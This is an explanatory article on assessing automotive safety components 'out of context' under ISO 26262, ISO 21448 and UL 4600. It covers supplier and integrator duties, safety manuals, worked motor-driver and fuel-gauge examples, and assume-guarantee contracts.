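# Elements out of context in safety arguments: what must be stated when a component is assessed without its system

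## What is an element out of context, and why assess a part before the whole exists?

An element out of context is a component that a supplier develops or assesses without full knowledge of the system that will contain it. The term is best known from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which calls it a "safety element out of context", or SEooC. A microcontroller is the usual example. The chip maker cannot know every car that will use the chip, so it assumes a vehicle system, derives safety requirements from that assumption, builds the chip to meet them and passes the assumptions on to the buyer. The buyer, or integrator, puts the chip into a real system and is responsible for the whole system. Suppliers provide operating systems, network software and object detectors to carmakers in much the same way.

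### Safety cases, items and elements

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this definition from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, to UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. The ISO 26262 definition, as they restate it, allows the argument to concern "items or elements" and doesn't mention a use or an environment.

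The difference matters to a component seller because under the British wording nobody can finish a safety case for a part that has no application yet, while under the ISO wording one is at least conceivable. Either way, the supplier can only contribute a piece of argument that the integrator later fits into a larger one. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) call such a piece an "argument-fragment" in *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis*, which seems apt.

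The item is the complete system or function that a safety argument must ultimately cover, such as automatic emergency braking in a particular car. An element is anything inside the item, from a whole subsystem down to a single hardware part or software unit. The vocabulary part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), reserves "component" for an element below the system level, such as a microcontroller, though engineers ordinarily use "component" and "element" interchangeably.

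### From fault to error to failure

In an emergency braking function, for example, a camera and a radar feed a detector, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. A decision routine divides the distance by the closing speed and requests braking if the result falls below 1.5 seconds.

ISO defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the memory cell that holds the distance to a stopped car. The fault produces an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, by changing the stored distance from 20 metres to 84. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. In this case, the detector no longer reports the obstacle where it is. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the true time to collision is 1.3 seconds, but the decision routine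 computes 5.6 seconds and, working as designed, does not brake.

The chain then repeats one level up. ISO notes that a subsystem in an error state can be a fault for the system around it, so the detector's error state becomes a fault in the braking function, which then fails to slow the car. The opposite bit flip, from 84 to 20, would make the function brake hard on an open road.

The chain can also break. If a fresh measurement overwrites the wrong distance a few hundredths of a second later, and the decision routine waits for several readings to agree, the error may disappear before it affects anything. The number of readings the routine waits for is a property of the item, so the detector's supplier may not know it.

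Harm can occur without a fault. A detector may miss pedestrians in dark clothing because its designers never got it to perform better. ISO 21448, the companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of limit and calls it a performance insufficiency, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions.

### Why the risk belongs to the item

ISO 26262 grades the required rigour in four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A, the least stringent, to ASIL D. As Koopman and Widen summarise the method, engineers consider each hazard's severity (how badly somebody could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the harm).

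These all depend on the system in which a detector is used. If the detector described above is installed in a car with an attentive driver, the driver can still brake when it misses an obstacle. A driverless shuttle has no driver to do this, and Koopman and Widen remark that controllability is a problematic notion for vehicles without a crew. In a delivery vehicle that moves at walking pace, the severity changes instead. The required level may therefore differ between the three vehicles, even though the software is identical. This is what Šljivo and colleagues mean when they call safety a system property. Engineers need a specific system before they can carry out the hazard analysis that the standards require.

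*Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree in safety related applications* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome) describes the safety case for DUST-EXPERT, a Microsoft Windows program that advises factories on how to handle explosive dusts. The safety case listed failures of Windows to display results or reach files, and treated them as acceptable because the user would notice a crash or a freeze. That is a good argument for an offline adviser, whose response speed doesn't affect safety. If a braking function ran on Windows, however, the same freeze would be a hazard if it happened at the wrong moment.

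A supplier who does not know the item has to assume one, along with its hazards and integrity level. ISO 26262 defines ASIL capability as the ability of an item or element to meet *assumed* safety requirements that carry a given ASIL. Suppliers tend to word their claims accordingly. For example, Texas Instruments describes one chip, a safety element out of context (SEooC), as an aid to achieving systematic integrity up to ASIL B. This is a much weaker claim than saying that any function running on the chip meets ASIL B.

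The main objection to building every component to ASIL D to avoid guessing the level it will need is cost, according to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, because an ASIL D component in an ASIL A item is expensive to build, adapt and maintain. Even if cost were no concern, a higher level would only bring more care in meeting the assumed requirements, without making those requirements correct. If the supplier assumed that a warning within 100 milliseconds would be enough and the brakes need it within 50, a component that fully meets its ASIL D requirements can still give the warning too late.

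### The commercial reason

Suppliers accept this guesswork because they sell one product many times. Renesas, a Japanese chip maker, develops most of its safety products as SEooCs and intends its SEooC software for a wide range of applications. The method also lets suppliers start developing a component before the design of the final item is settled, according to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026). Intertek tests and certifies products and Renesas sells them, so both have an interest in describing the method favorably.

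Šljivo and colleagues cite estimates that verification evidence costs more than 100 US dollars per line of code, and up to 1,000 for highly critical applications. For a component of 50,000 lines, that is at least 5 million dollars, and perhaps 50 million. A supplier with ten customers would much rather pay that once. But Šljivo and colleagues also point out that while engineers reuse code readily, the evidence behind it depends on context in many ways, and a new system can invalidate that evidence even if the code hasn't changed.

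Doubts about how well the method works along a real supply chain are nearly as old as the standard. An SAE paper, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), examined the difficulties of dividing the safety work between carmaker, first-tier supplier and chip maker. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety applications, announced a talk by an engineer at Volvo Cars in *The SEooC concept driven into extreme* (2024). The announcement predicted that the concept would grow in importance as cars become more automated, and that the "how-to" would develop at the same time, which implies that practice had not yet caught up.

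### The term in ISO 26262 and UL 4600

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a safety element out of context (SEooC) as a safety-related element that is not developed for a specific item. The ELISA glossary adds that an SEooC has assumptions of use for an assumed context. These are conditions that the integrator must meet for the supplier's claims to hold. They are normally given in a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* describes as the constraints and required activities for integrating such an element.

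An element out of context can be as large as a whole system. The guideline part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives three worked examples of a safety element out of context (SEooC): a system, a hardware component and a software component. "Out of context" means only that the element was not developed for a particular item.

UL 4600 extends the missing context beyond the vehicle. UL (2023) uses "item" for everything that materially affects the safety of the autonomous vehicle, including infrastructure, services and support processes. A route planner that runs in a data centre can therefore be part of the item. Someone assessing a laser scanner out of context may have to make assumptions about the depot that cleans its lens as well as about the vehicle's wiring. UL 4600 also gives no credit for a human who supervises the driving, so a supplier working towards it cannot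 assume that an alert driver will catch the component's errors.

### Three other ways to supply a component

When a supplier builds a component to a customer's specification, the item it will go into is known. The carmaker analyses the item's hazards and gives the supplier safety requirements with an ASIL already assigned. A development interface agreement sets out which company performs each activity and what evidence they exchange. According to Intertek, an SEooC supplier has to create and justify the information that the carmaker would otherwise have provided.

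Qualification begins with existing software. Engineers specify what it must do in its new role and gather evidence that it does so. An SEooC supplier instead develops the component under the standard from the start, against requirements the supplier has assumed.

The third route is a service record. ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument for a candidate whose definition and conditions of use are identical, or very nearly so, to those of something already in operation. Bishop and colleagues give a formula for how far a record can carry such an argument. If software starts with $N$ faults, and users suffer each fault $d$ times before somebody fixes it, then after a total usage time $t$ the mean time to failure is at least

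$$\mathrm{MTTF}(t) \geq \frac{e\,t}{N\,d}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

With 100 initial faults, immediate repair ($d = 1$) and 10,000 years of use summed over all copies, the guaranteed figure is about 272 years. If the supplier then ships an upgrade that adds ten new faults, those faults alone hold the guarantee below about 27 years after 100 years of combined use. A long record, though very valuable for a product that stays the same, is therefore worth very little for one that changes every few months. The record also applies only to similar use, because it contains no evidence of faults that earlier customers never triggered.

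People do confuse these routes. Electronic Design lists proven in use, software qualification and development in the context of an item among the "options" for creating an SEooC, while ISO treats the proven-in-use argument in a separate clause. It helps a buyer to keep them apart because each calls for different evidence. Development in context calls for a specification and an agreement, qualification for its results, proven in use for field data, and an SEooC for a list of assumptions.

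### Counterparts in other sectors

Other industries have the same problem and their own terms for it.

| Sector | Term | Where it comes from | Main difference from an SEooC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Compliant item with a safety manual | IEC 61508 | "Item" can mean the supplied component |
| Railways | Generic product safety case | EN 50129 | The supplier's argument is itself a safety case; others follow for the type of application and the specific installation |
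| Aviation | Reusable software component | FAA Advisory Circular 20-148, alongside DO-178C | Covers software only |
| Medical devices | Software of unknown provenance | IEC 62304 | Covers software that nobody made for the device, or that lacks adequate development records |

The word "item" in the industrial row is easy to misread, because ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508 but changed the word's meaning. A compliant item in IEC 61508 may be a bought part, whereas the item in ISO 26262 is the thing that the part goes into. IEC 61508 is also under revision, and a draft of the third edition of its vocabulary, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

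Šljivo and colleagues compare aviation's reusable software component with the SEooC, since both are meant for reuse. The medical term differs from both because it marks a lack of evidence, whereas the SEooC supplier promises to provide some. Bishop and colleagues use a similar term, "software of uncertain pedigree", for safety-related systems in general. Their remedies fall mostly to the integrator, who can isolate the software, restrict the features that the rest of the system can reach, check its results from outside, or show that its failures are rare enough to need no such defence.

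### The other "out of context"

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), uses "out of context" differently. One stage of its method covers "out of context operation", which means that a finished system has left the conditions for which its designers planned autonomous operation. Those conditions are close to what the car industry calls the operational design domain. One example is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot detect when it has crossed the boundary. The safety argument has to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and keeps the risk low while outside it.

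An SEooC is out of context during development, because its supplier doesn't know the item it will go into, whereas the York robot is out of context during operation, though its developers may have known everything about its design. Both can apply to one vehicle. Suppose a carmaker plans a car for daytime use only and buys a detector whose supplier assumed daylight. If the car is still driving after dusk, it has left its operating domain, and the supplier's claims about the detector no longer apply.

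## What do the supplier and the integrator each have to do?

Clause 9 of ISO 26262's Part 10, the standard's guideline, describes the out-of-context procedure. It covers the supplier's work, from the first assumptions to the recorded results, and the integrator's comparison of those assumptions with the real system. The clause has kept its number and its two subclauses, on development and on use cases, since the first edition of Part 10 in 2012. A third edition may change the details. ISO uses periodic reviews to decide whether to revise a standard, and the review of Part 9 of the current edition, ISO (2018), closed in March 2024.

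Part 10 is informative, meaning it explains the standard without adding requirements, and other parts prevail if they conflict with it. The binding duty is in Part 2, on safety management. In *Critical systems Linux*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ward (2018) cites clause 6.4.5.6 b), which requires someone to establish "the validity of the assumptions on the intended use and context" of an element developed separately from an item. The quoted text doesn't specify who must do this, but Ward, an engineer at HORIBA MIRA, takes it to be the integrator.

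### Assuming a car for a motor driver

*Safety Element out of Context*, the 2012 SAE paper, applies the procedure to a driver for electric motor control, meaning software that operates the motor on behalf of other programs. It is a "complex device driver" in AUTOSAR, a software architecture that many carmakers share. Such drivers may access the hardware directly instead of going through the standard layers. The example is meant to represent a wide range of uses, including electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the force of the person steering, and "X-by-wire" systems, in which electrical signals replace a mechanical link.

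Before the supplier can write a requirement for this motor driver, it has to assume the system-level decisions that the requirement would normally follow from. In the sequence ISO sets out, a hazard analysis identifies hazardous events, and each event gets a safety goal with an ASIL. A functional safety concept then specifies what functionality will achieve the goal, and a technical safety concept specifies how hardware and software will implement it. The requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software come last. According to Intertek, an SEooC supplier starts this sequence with assumed hazards, assumed safety goals and an ASIL based on plausible use.

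For the motor driver, the hazard might be that the motor turns the wheels without a command. Suppose the supplier assumes an ASIL D safety goal against this, and that a wrong steering torque becomes dangerous only after 50 milliseconds. The functional safety concept is to switch the motor off. In the technical safety concept, the motor driver compares the measured motor current with the requested current and raises an alarm within 25 milliseconds of a fault. A separate monitoring circuit then cuts the power within another 20 milliseconds, so the whole reaction takes at most 45 milliseconds.

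Only the 25 milliseconds are a requirement on the supplier's own code, while the 50 and the 20 are assumptions about a car that doesn't exist yet. According to Intertek, the method regularly has the supplier use assumptions about external safety mechanisms, timing budgets and interfaces in place of the vehicle-level architecture, and design only the inside of the element.

From there, the supplier develops the software much like any other under ISO 26262, with an architecture, unit tests, integration tests and verification against the software safety requirements. It may adapt the lifecycle if it justifies and documents the changes. The supplier can show on a test bench that the alarm comes within 25 milliseconds, but bench testing can't show that 50 milliseconds is the right limit for a particular car.

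The records this work produces are called "work products". Embitel, an engineering company that serves carmakers, lists several that the supplier should hand over. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways a part can fail and traces the consequences. A version called FMEDA adds whether built-in diagnostics would detect each failure. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The supplier also hands over the safety requirements and the assumptions behind them, which the integrator will need most.

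### How the steps differ for a system, a chip and a program

The steps are much the same at every level, but where the supplier starts depends on the level. Coggle's *Part 10. Guideline on ISO26262*, an anonymous outline of the clause, gives the headings of the steps, which apply to the steering example as follows.

| Level | Steering example | What the supplier assumes first | Where the element goes |
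|---|---|---|---|
| System | A complete power-steering unit | The scope of the unit and the safety requirements on it | Into the item |
| Hardware component | The microcontroller in that unit | Technical safety requirements, and the design of the system around the chip | Into a system |
| Software component | The motor driver that runs on the chip | The scope of the software and its safety requirements | Into the software and hardware of a control unit |

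The whole steering unit directly affects how a vehicle moves, so its supplier makes assumptions about vehicles, speeds and people. The chip maker's assumptions are mostly about electronics, such as whether an outside circuit will restart the chip if it hangs. Because the chip is further from any hazard, its maker has to assume more about the parts in between.

Hardware also wears out and fails at random, so a chip maker must calculate failure rates as well as avoid design mistakes. The relevant rules are in Part 5 of ISO 26262 and the parts it references, according to *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018). That paper compares the ASIL D requirements with the objectives of DO-254, the design assurance standard for airborne electronics, to judge how far a chip developed for cars already meets them. An aircraft is very different from the context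 the chip maker assumed, so even if the two processes match well, the assumptions would still need to be checked.

A supplier who sells to many customers will offer configuration options. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), which concerns digital hardware, says the supplier should verify an SEooC in every possible configuration or argue why that is unnecessary. Ten on-off options give 1,024 configurations, which a machine can work through, but thirty give more than a billion. The customer still has to check the assumptions however many configurations the supplier has verified, so the paper's description of an SEooC as a "plug and play device" is misleading.

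*Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers whether a supplier can turn an existing program into an SEooC. Its example is Jailhouse, which divides one computer into isolated cells so that safety-critical and ordinary software can share it. Jailhouse was not developed as a vehicle component, but the standard, as the paper quotes it, describes SEooC software as developed "based on assumptions, in accordance with ISO 26262". Somebody would therefore have to show that the original development complied, or change the software until it could pass, and either is harder than listing assumptions for a finished program. The paper treats proof that the cells cannot interfere with each other as a starting point and considers certification a long way off.

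Clause 4.4.3 of ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a fault, gives a shorter version of the procedure under the title "SOTIF-related element out of context" (ISO, 2022). SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the procedure to a trajectory planner, software that chooses the path and speed a car will follow over the next moments. The supplier again assumes how the vehicle will use the component, but here it derives from that assumption which insufficiencies matter and how often each may occur. It then documents the assumptions of use and the conditions that trigger the insufficiencies. The carmaker checks whether the assumptions hold when it analyses the functions of the whole vehicle.

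### The safety manual

The integrator learns all this mainly from the safety manual. The idea comes from IEC 61508, which sets requirements for the manual in an annex to Part 2. *A Business Model for selling components with safety certificates*, by Bergenhem, Skarin and Wenger, proposed bringing the manual into the car industry at a time when ISO 26262 did not specify one. The paper reproduces lists of typical contents from a handbook on IEC 61508, with different lists for hardware and software.

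A hardware manual specifies the component's functions, configuration and failure modes, with an estimated rate for each failure mode. It also states which failures the internal diagnostics detect and how the diagnostics can fail. The integrator of the steering unit needs the microcontroller's failure rates to work out how often the whole unit will fail.

The software list covers the configurations and assumptions, the outstanding anomalies (known bugs), the constraints on the interfaces, the exact compiler and version, the way to request a change, and a justification for the manual's claims. It has no failure rates. The compiler is listed because an integrator who builds the motor driver with a different one gets machine code that differs from what the supplier tested. The list also includes the minimum knowledge that the supplier expects of the integrator. For example, a supplier may reasonably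 expect the integrator's engineers to know how to schedule a task that must run every millisecond, but it should write this assumption down.

A useful entry in the motor driver's manual would be "the integrator shall provide a circuit that removes motor power within 20 milliseconds of the alarm". "The integrator shall ensure a safe reaction to alarms" would be nearly useless, because no test could show that the integrator had failed to meet it.

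Xefracert's *SEooC*, a consultancy's guide, treats the requirements in the manual as an extra input to the integrator's own requirements, and the project's safety plan has to allow for them. The integrator also has to run extra integration tests to verify that it meets the assumptions, and to analyse and test the interfaces between the element and the rest of the vehicle. Buying a component with safety evidence therefore saves development work but adds integration work, and a project that plans only for the purchase will run short of time at the end.

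Manuals from different suppliers may not fit together. An abstract for a talk by the engineer Martin Oberkönig, in an IQPC conference agenda, compares system development to a jigsaw puzzle in which some suppliers keep the edges of their pieces fuzzy to stay flexible. The integrator has to work out which assumptions of one element another element already satisfies, and how to handle optional ones. Suppose the motor driver's supplier assumes that the microcontroller detects corrupted memory, but the microcontroller's manual requires software to start the memory test each time the power comes on. An integrator who reads only the summaries may mark both entries as satisfied even though nothing in the car starts the test.

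### When an assumption does not match

At integration, engineers compare the item's safety requirements with those the supplier assumed. If the two differ, Embitel writes, the engineers start the change management process in Part 8 of the standard and perform an impact analysis to work out the options. They can change the item, change the component, or argue that the difference is harmless.

Suppose a carmaker buys the motor driver, and the carmaker's monitoring circuit needs 40 milliseconds to cut the power instead of the 20 the supplier assumed. The reaction now takes $25 + 40 = 65$ milliseconds, which exceeds the limit of 50. ISO calls this limit the fault tolerant time interval, the time a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

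Changing the item would mean fitting a faster circuit, which would bring the total back to 45 milliseconds. The motor driver and its evidence would stay the same, but each car would cost more to build, and late in a project the circuit boards may already be in production.

Changing the component would mean making it raise the alarm earlier. If the motor driver reacted within 8 milliseconds, the total would be 48 milliseconds. But the software would have less time to average out noise in the current measurement, so it would raise more false alarms. Every false alarm switches off the power assistance. The supplier would also have to repeat its verification, and either maintain a special version for one customer or move all its customers to the new one.

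To argue that the difference is harmless, the carmaker needs evidence that 50 milliseconds was too strict for this car. Perhaps the motor steers by itself only while parking, below 10 kilometres per hour, and tests show that 100 milliseconds of wrong torque cannot move the car far enough to hit anything. Then 65 milliseconds is acceptable. The argument holds only for that function, so the carmaker has to reopen the analysis if a later update lets the motor steer on motorways. Arguing that the difference is harmless is usually the easiest option when a deadline is near, so an assessor should examine it most closely.

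Some mismatches concern the safe reaction itself rather than a number. Bergenhem and colleagues give the example of a lower-level function whose safe reaction is to stop the car, which becomes unsafe when another vehicle is approaching fast from behind. The steering applications in the SAE paper have the same problem. With ordinary power steering, switching off the motor leaves the driver with heavier steering. In a steer-by-wire car with no mechanical link, it may leave the car with no steering. A quicker alarm would only take the steering away sooner. The carmaker would need a second motor or another way to keep steering, and the supplier might have to replace the reaction it designed the software around.

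### Who agreed to do what

Clause 5 of Part 8, on distributed development, covers the development interface agreement. In a commissioned project, the two companies can settle it before the work begins. But Embitel lists it among the work products that an SEooC supplier provides after development. The supplier has then finished its share before it has a buyer to agree with, so in practice the document has to record what the supplier has already done and leave the buyer to accept the remaining work.

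For the motor driver, such an agreement might state that the supplier has tested the alarm time on a reference board. The integrator would repeat that test on its own control unit, test that the monitoring circuit cuts the power, and validate the steering in the vehicle. The agreement should also settle who informs whom if somebody finds a defect two years after the sale. A supplier with forty customers needs to know which of them use the affected version. ISO lists the management of safety anomalies among the changes in the 2018 edition.

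If a customer commissions a software library for its own system and has the supplier develop it separately, Xefracert advises checking the same clause of Part 8.

*Safety Element out of Context* finds that distributing requirements through assumptions is inherently ambiguous, which makes it difficult to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. The first-tier supplier that builds the steering unit, for example, is the integrator for the chip and the motor driver but a supplier to the carmaker. If the chip maker assumes a stable supply voltage, the first-tier supplier can't guarantee this from within the unit, so it has to pass the assumption on to the carmaker, who designs the power supply. The assumption therefore crosses two contracts before it reaches a company that can check it. If it never reaches the carmaker and the motor fails, each company may still have a document showing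 that it did its part. The paper proposes extensions to make the SEooC concept more usable, with the motor driver as the test case.

*Safety of software intensive systems from first principles*, a white paper from the software company Codethink, calls the SEooC "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems that include complex software, because engineers cannot feasibly consider the safety of software apart from the system in which it runs. This goes too far as a criticism of the procedure, since the supplier does consider a system, though an assumed one. The objection is stronger for large software. The motor driver has a handful of inputs and outputs, and a competent team can list what it needs from its surroundings. A general-purpose operating system offers thousands of functions that programs can combine in any order, so the list of assumptions might be too long to write, let alone check.

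### Selling a component with a certificate

A buyer who has to check all this will want to see the supplier's documents, which suppliers are reluctant to show. In the usual arrangement, as Bergenhem and colleagues describe it, the customer asks for the safety case, requirements and detailed designs, the companies go through them in joint meetings, and the supplier exposes trade secrets because it might lose the sale if it refused.

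Their alternative is to give the customer a safety manual and a certificate. They divide the work between a "good guy" and a "bad guy". The good guy helps the supplier find and fix gaps in the component's safety. The bad guy is an accredited assessor who may point out gaps but, to stay independent, must not help close them. The assessor examines the complete safety case under the assumed context and writes a report, which stays secret. A certification body can then issue a certificate based on that report. The supplier may publish the certificate on its website, and hands over the manual once negotiations have begun. When the customer's real requirements are known, the companies compare the assumed context with the true one, and the supplier corrects the gaps.

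The proposal would avoid much duplicated review, but it would also require buyers to trust people they haven't chosen. Bergenhem and colleagues describe a certification body that need not have the technical competence to judge the particular product. It adds independence by overseeing an assessor who does. A carmaker who doubts the assessor gains little from this oversight, and they admit that carmakers may not trust the third party and will want to "take a look behind the scene".

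They also expect the assumptions to cause problems. Suppliers often develop an SEooC with a likely customer in mind, so its assumptions are tied to that customer and it is less generic than it looks. The next customer then wants changes, which probably mean paying for certification again. Sometimes the real vehicle's sensors or architecture make an assumption impossible to meet. Bergenhem and colleagues also do not claim that the certificate establishes whether the component is safe in the finished vehicle. For the motor driver, a certificate could confirm that the supplier properly demonstrated the 25-millisecond alarm, but the carmaker would still have to discover the slow monitoring circuit itself.

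### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 considers the same component as part of the finished vehicle. According to Philip Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), most teams will use it as an umbrella over ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, says its purpose is to judge whether a safety case credibly explains why an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO 26262 evidence for a motor driver can therefore support a UL 4600 safety case, but it has to fit into an argument about the whole vehicle.

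A supplier who works from the free draft of UL 4600 is two editions behind. That draft, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is dated 13 December 2019, is free for personal use, and is nearly identical to the first edition of April 2020. The second edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements a component supplier most needs, those on safety cases, on faults and hazards, and on assessment. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced, and the ANSI web store lists the 2023 edition as the most recent.

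An element out of context can support a vehicle's safety case only if its supplier provides three kinds of information. The first is the assumptions, which are the conditions the integrator must meet, such as keeping the supply voltage between 9 and 16 volts. The second is the assessed properties, such as the alarm time, which somebody has checked under those conditions. The third is the fault model, which lists the faults the supplier considered and how they appear at the element's boundary. For example, the torque might drop to zero, stick at its last value or reverse. If the supplier never considered a reversed torque, the integrator can't tell whether the monitoring circuit would catch it, even if the alarm time is good.

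UL 4600 requires some specific records, such as a hazard log, but it doesn't mandate an overall design process, and it allows any reasonable method for listing the hazards. A supplier that already follows ISO 26262 therefore doesn't have to repeat its development in a different order. However, a buyer can't infer much about how the supplier worked from conformance to UL 4600.

UL 4600 conformance is also a weaker claim than buyers may expect from the UL name, which many people know from product safety marks. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the standard is not a test, and quotes Koopman as saying "We're not standardizing the product". The standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so a supplier can't conclude from an assessment that its motor driver steers well enough for a robotaxi. Even for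 the complete vehicle, the standard describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

The assessor's role is also narrower than the word suggests. Koopman explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may belong to the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report states how far the system conforms to the standard but doesn't reveal the contents of the safety case, which the developer need not show to any outsider. If the supplier of the motor driver handed over only such a report, the carmaker would learn that the safety case was complete and traceable, but not that the supplier had relied on a circuit that cuts the power within 20 milliseconds.

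## Which assumptions must be stated at the boundary?

A condition belongs in the safety manual if one of the supplier's claims would become false without it. The motor driver's 25-millisecond alarm depends on the processor's clock rate but not on the size of the car's tyres, so its supplier has to state the clock rate and can leave out the tyre size. Most conditions are harder to spot, and a supplier who writes down only what comes to mind will miss whole groups of them.

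### Eight kinds of assumption

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, use the software behind a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles as an example. One program converts a tank sensor's reading into a percentage. Others filter out the effect of fuel sloshing and drive the gauge and a warning lamp. If the gauge is wrong, the driver can run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power, so the function would merit ASIL C.

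The program that reads the sensor has a simple job. If $f_i$ is the reading, $f_{\min}$ the reading for an empty tank and $f_{\max}$ the reading for a full one, its output is

$$f_o = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(100,\ \left\lfloor 100 \times \frac{f_i - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}} \right\rfloor\right)\right),$$

which is a percentage, rounded down and kept between 0 and 100. Suppose an empty tank reads 50 and a full one 850. A reading of 450 then gives 50%. If a carmaker fits a tank that reads 130 when empty and forgets to change the settings, the gauge shows 10% when the fuel has run out, although the program has computed exactly what its supplier promised.

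This small program depends on more than the settings. In the table below, the assumptions about the sensor, the processor and the memory come from Graydon and Bate, and the others extend their example.

| What the assumption concerns | Example for the fuel gauge | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their ranges | The tank has a float-type sensor, read through a converter with at least 8 bits | The formula misreads the different sensor that liquefied gas requires |
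| Timing | The operating system starts the program every 100 milliseconds | The filter averages over the wrong period |
| Computing resources | The processor runs at 200 megahertz, within 4 megahertz | The program takes longer than the supplier measured |
| Services of other components | No interrupt handler writes to the program's memory | The fuel level changes at random |
| Configuration | The settings for "empty" and "full" match the tank | The gauge shows fuel in an empty tank |
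| Operating environment | The vehicle does not stand on a steep slope for long | Fuel collects at one end of the tank and the reading is wrong |
| People | The driver refuels soon after the lamp lights | The engine stops despite a correct warning |
| Maintenance | A workshop that replaces the sensor checks the settings again | The gauge becomes wrong years after the sale |

The groups overlap, but this does no harm because they are only prompts for finding assumptions. A compiler setting, for example, belongs to configuration but also affects the program's speed and memory use. Assumptions about drivers and workshops are probably the easiest to forget, since the supplier can't test them on a bench and never meets the people concerned. A machine-learning component also depends on its training data.

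Most of a component's guarantees depend on the same compiler and processor settings, and a full description of those settings can be long. Graydon and Bate suggest giving such a set of assumptions a single name to keep the guarantees readable.

### From a vague assumption to a checkable one

The decision routine for emergency braking described earlier requests braking when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Its supplier might write in the safety manual that "the integrator shall provide up-to-date distance data". A carmaker whose data is 80 milliseconds old will probably consider it up to date.

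A checkable version would be "Whenever the routine reads a distance, no more than 50 milliseconds have passed since the sensor measured it." This gives a limit and the two moments an engineer has to measure between. "Whenever" applies the limit to every reading, which matters because an average age of 30 milliseconds could include occasional readings that are 200 milliseconds old. With logged timestamps, an engineer can check the assumption in an afternoon if the clocks agree. If the clocks of the sensor and the routine differ by 10 milliseconds, a measured age of 45 milliseconds could actually be 55, so the supplier should also state how closely the clocks have to match.

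### Contracts as pairs of assumption and guarantee

A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption restricts the environment and the guarantee restricts the component, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) explains. For the decision routine, the pair could be:

- $A$: whenever the routine reads a distance, the measurement is at most 50 milliseconds old.
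- $G$: the routine requests braking while the true time to collision is still at least 1.4 seconds.

The supplier can derive $G$ from the delays. At a constant closing speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. The data can be up to 50 milliseconds old. Suppose the routine takes up to another 40 milliseconds, including the wait for its next cycle. The request then comes at most 90 milliseconds after the true time to collision passes 1.5 seconds, so at least 1.41 seconds remain.

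Now suppose the carmaker's network delivers the distance after 80 milliseconds. The request can then come 120 milliseconds late, when only 1.38 seconds are left. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the gap shrinks by another 45 centimetres during the extra 30 milliseconds. The routine has no defect and the supplier's evidence is still correct, but that evidence applies to conditions that do not occur in this car.

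$G$ applies only when $A$ holds, so the carmaker can't tell from the pair $(A, G)$ alone whether the routine will be slightly late or useless. The supplier could avoid this by stating that with data up to $a$ seconds old, at least $1.46 - a$ seconds remain. The carmaker can then calculate that at least 1.38 seconds remain and check whether that is enough for the brakes. Suppliers should write guarantees in this form wherever they know how the guarantee depends on the assumption. The routine's response to missing data is part of its failure behaviour, which needs a separate description.

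Researchers have defined contracts in several ways, and the monograph *Contracts for System Design* tries to bring their results together. A compact version appears in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026). Let $\mathbb{M}$ be the set of all conceivable behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete history of what happens at the boundary. $A$ and $G$ are subsets of $\mathbb{M}$. A component with the set of behaviours $M$ satisfies the contract if

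$$M \cap A \subseteq G,$$

meaning that each of its behaviours that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Behaviours outside $A$ don't count against the component, so replacing $G$ with $G \cup (\mathbb{M} \setminus A)$ changes nothing. Mathematicians call this the saturated form, and the definitions below use it.

A supplier can satisfy any contract by assuming something impossible, such as data that is zero milliseconds old, so a buyer should read the assumptions before the guarantees.

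**Composition** gives the contract of several components working together:

$$G = \bigcap_{l} G_l, \qquad A = \Big(\bigcap_{l} A_l\Big) \cup \Big(\mathbb{M} \setminus \bigcap_{l} G_l\Big).$$

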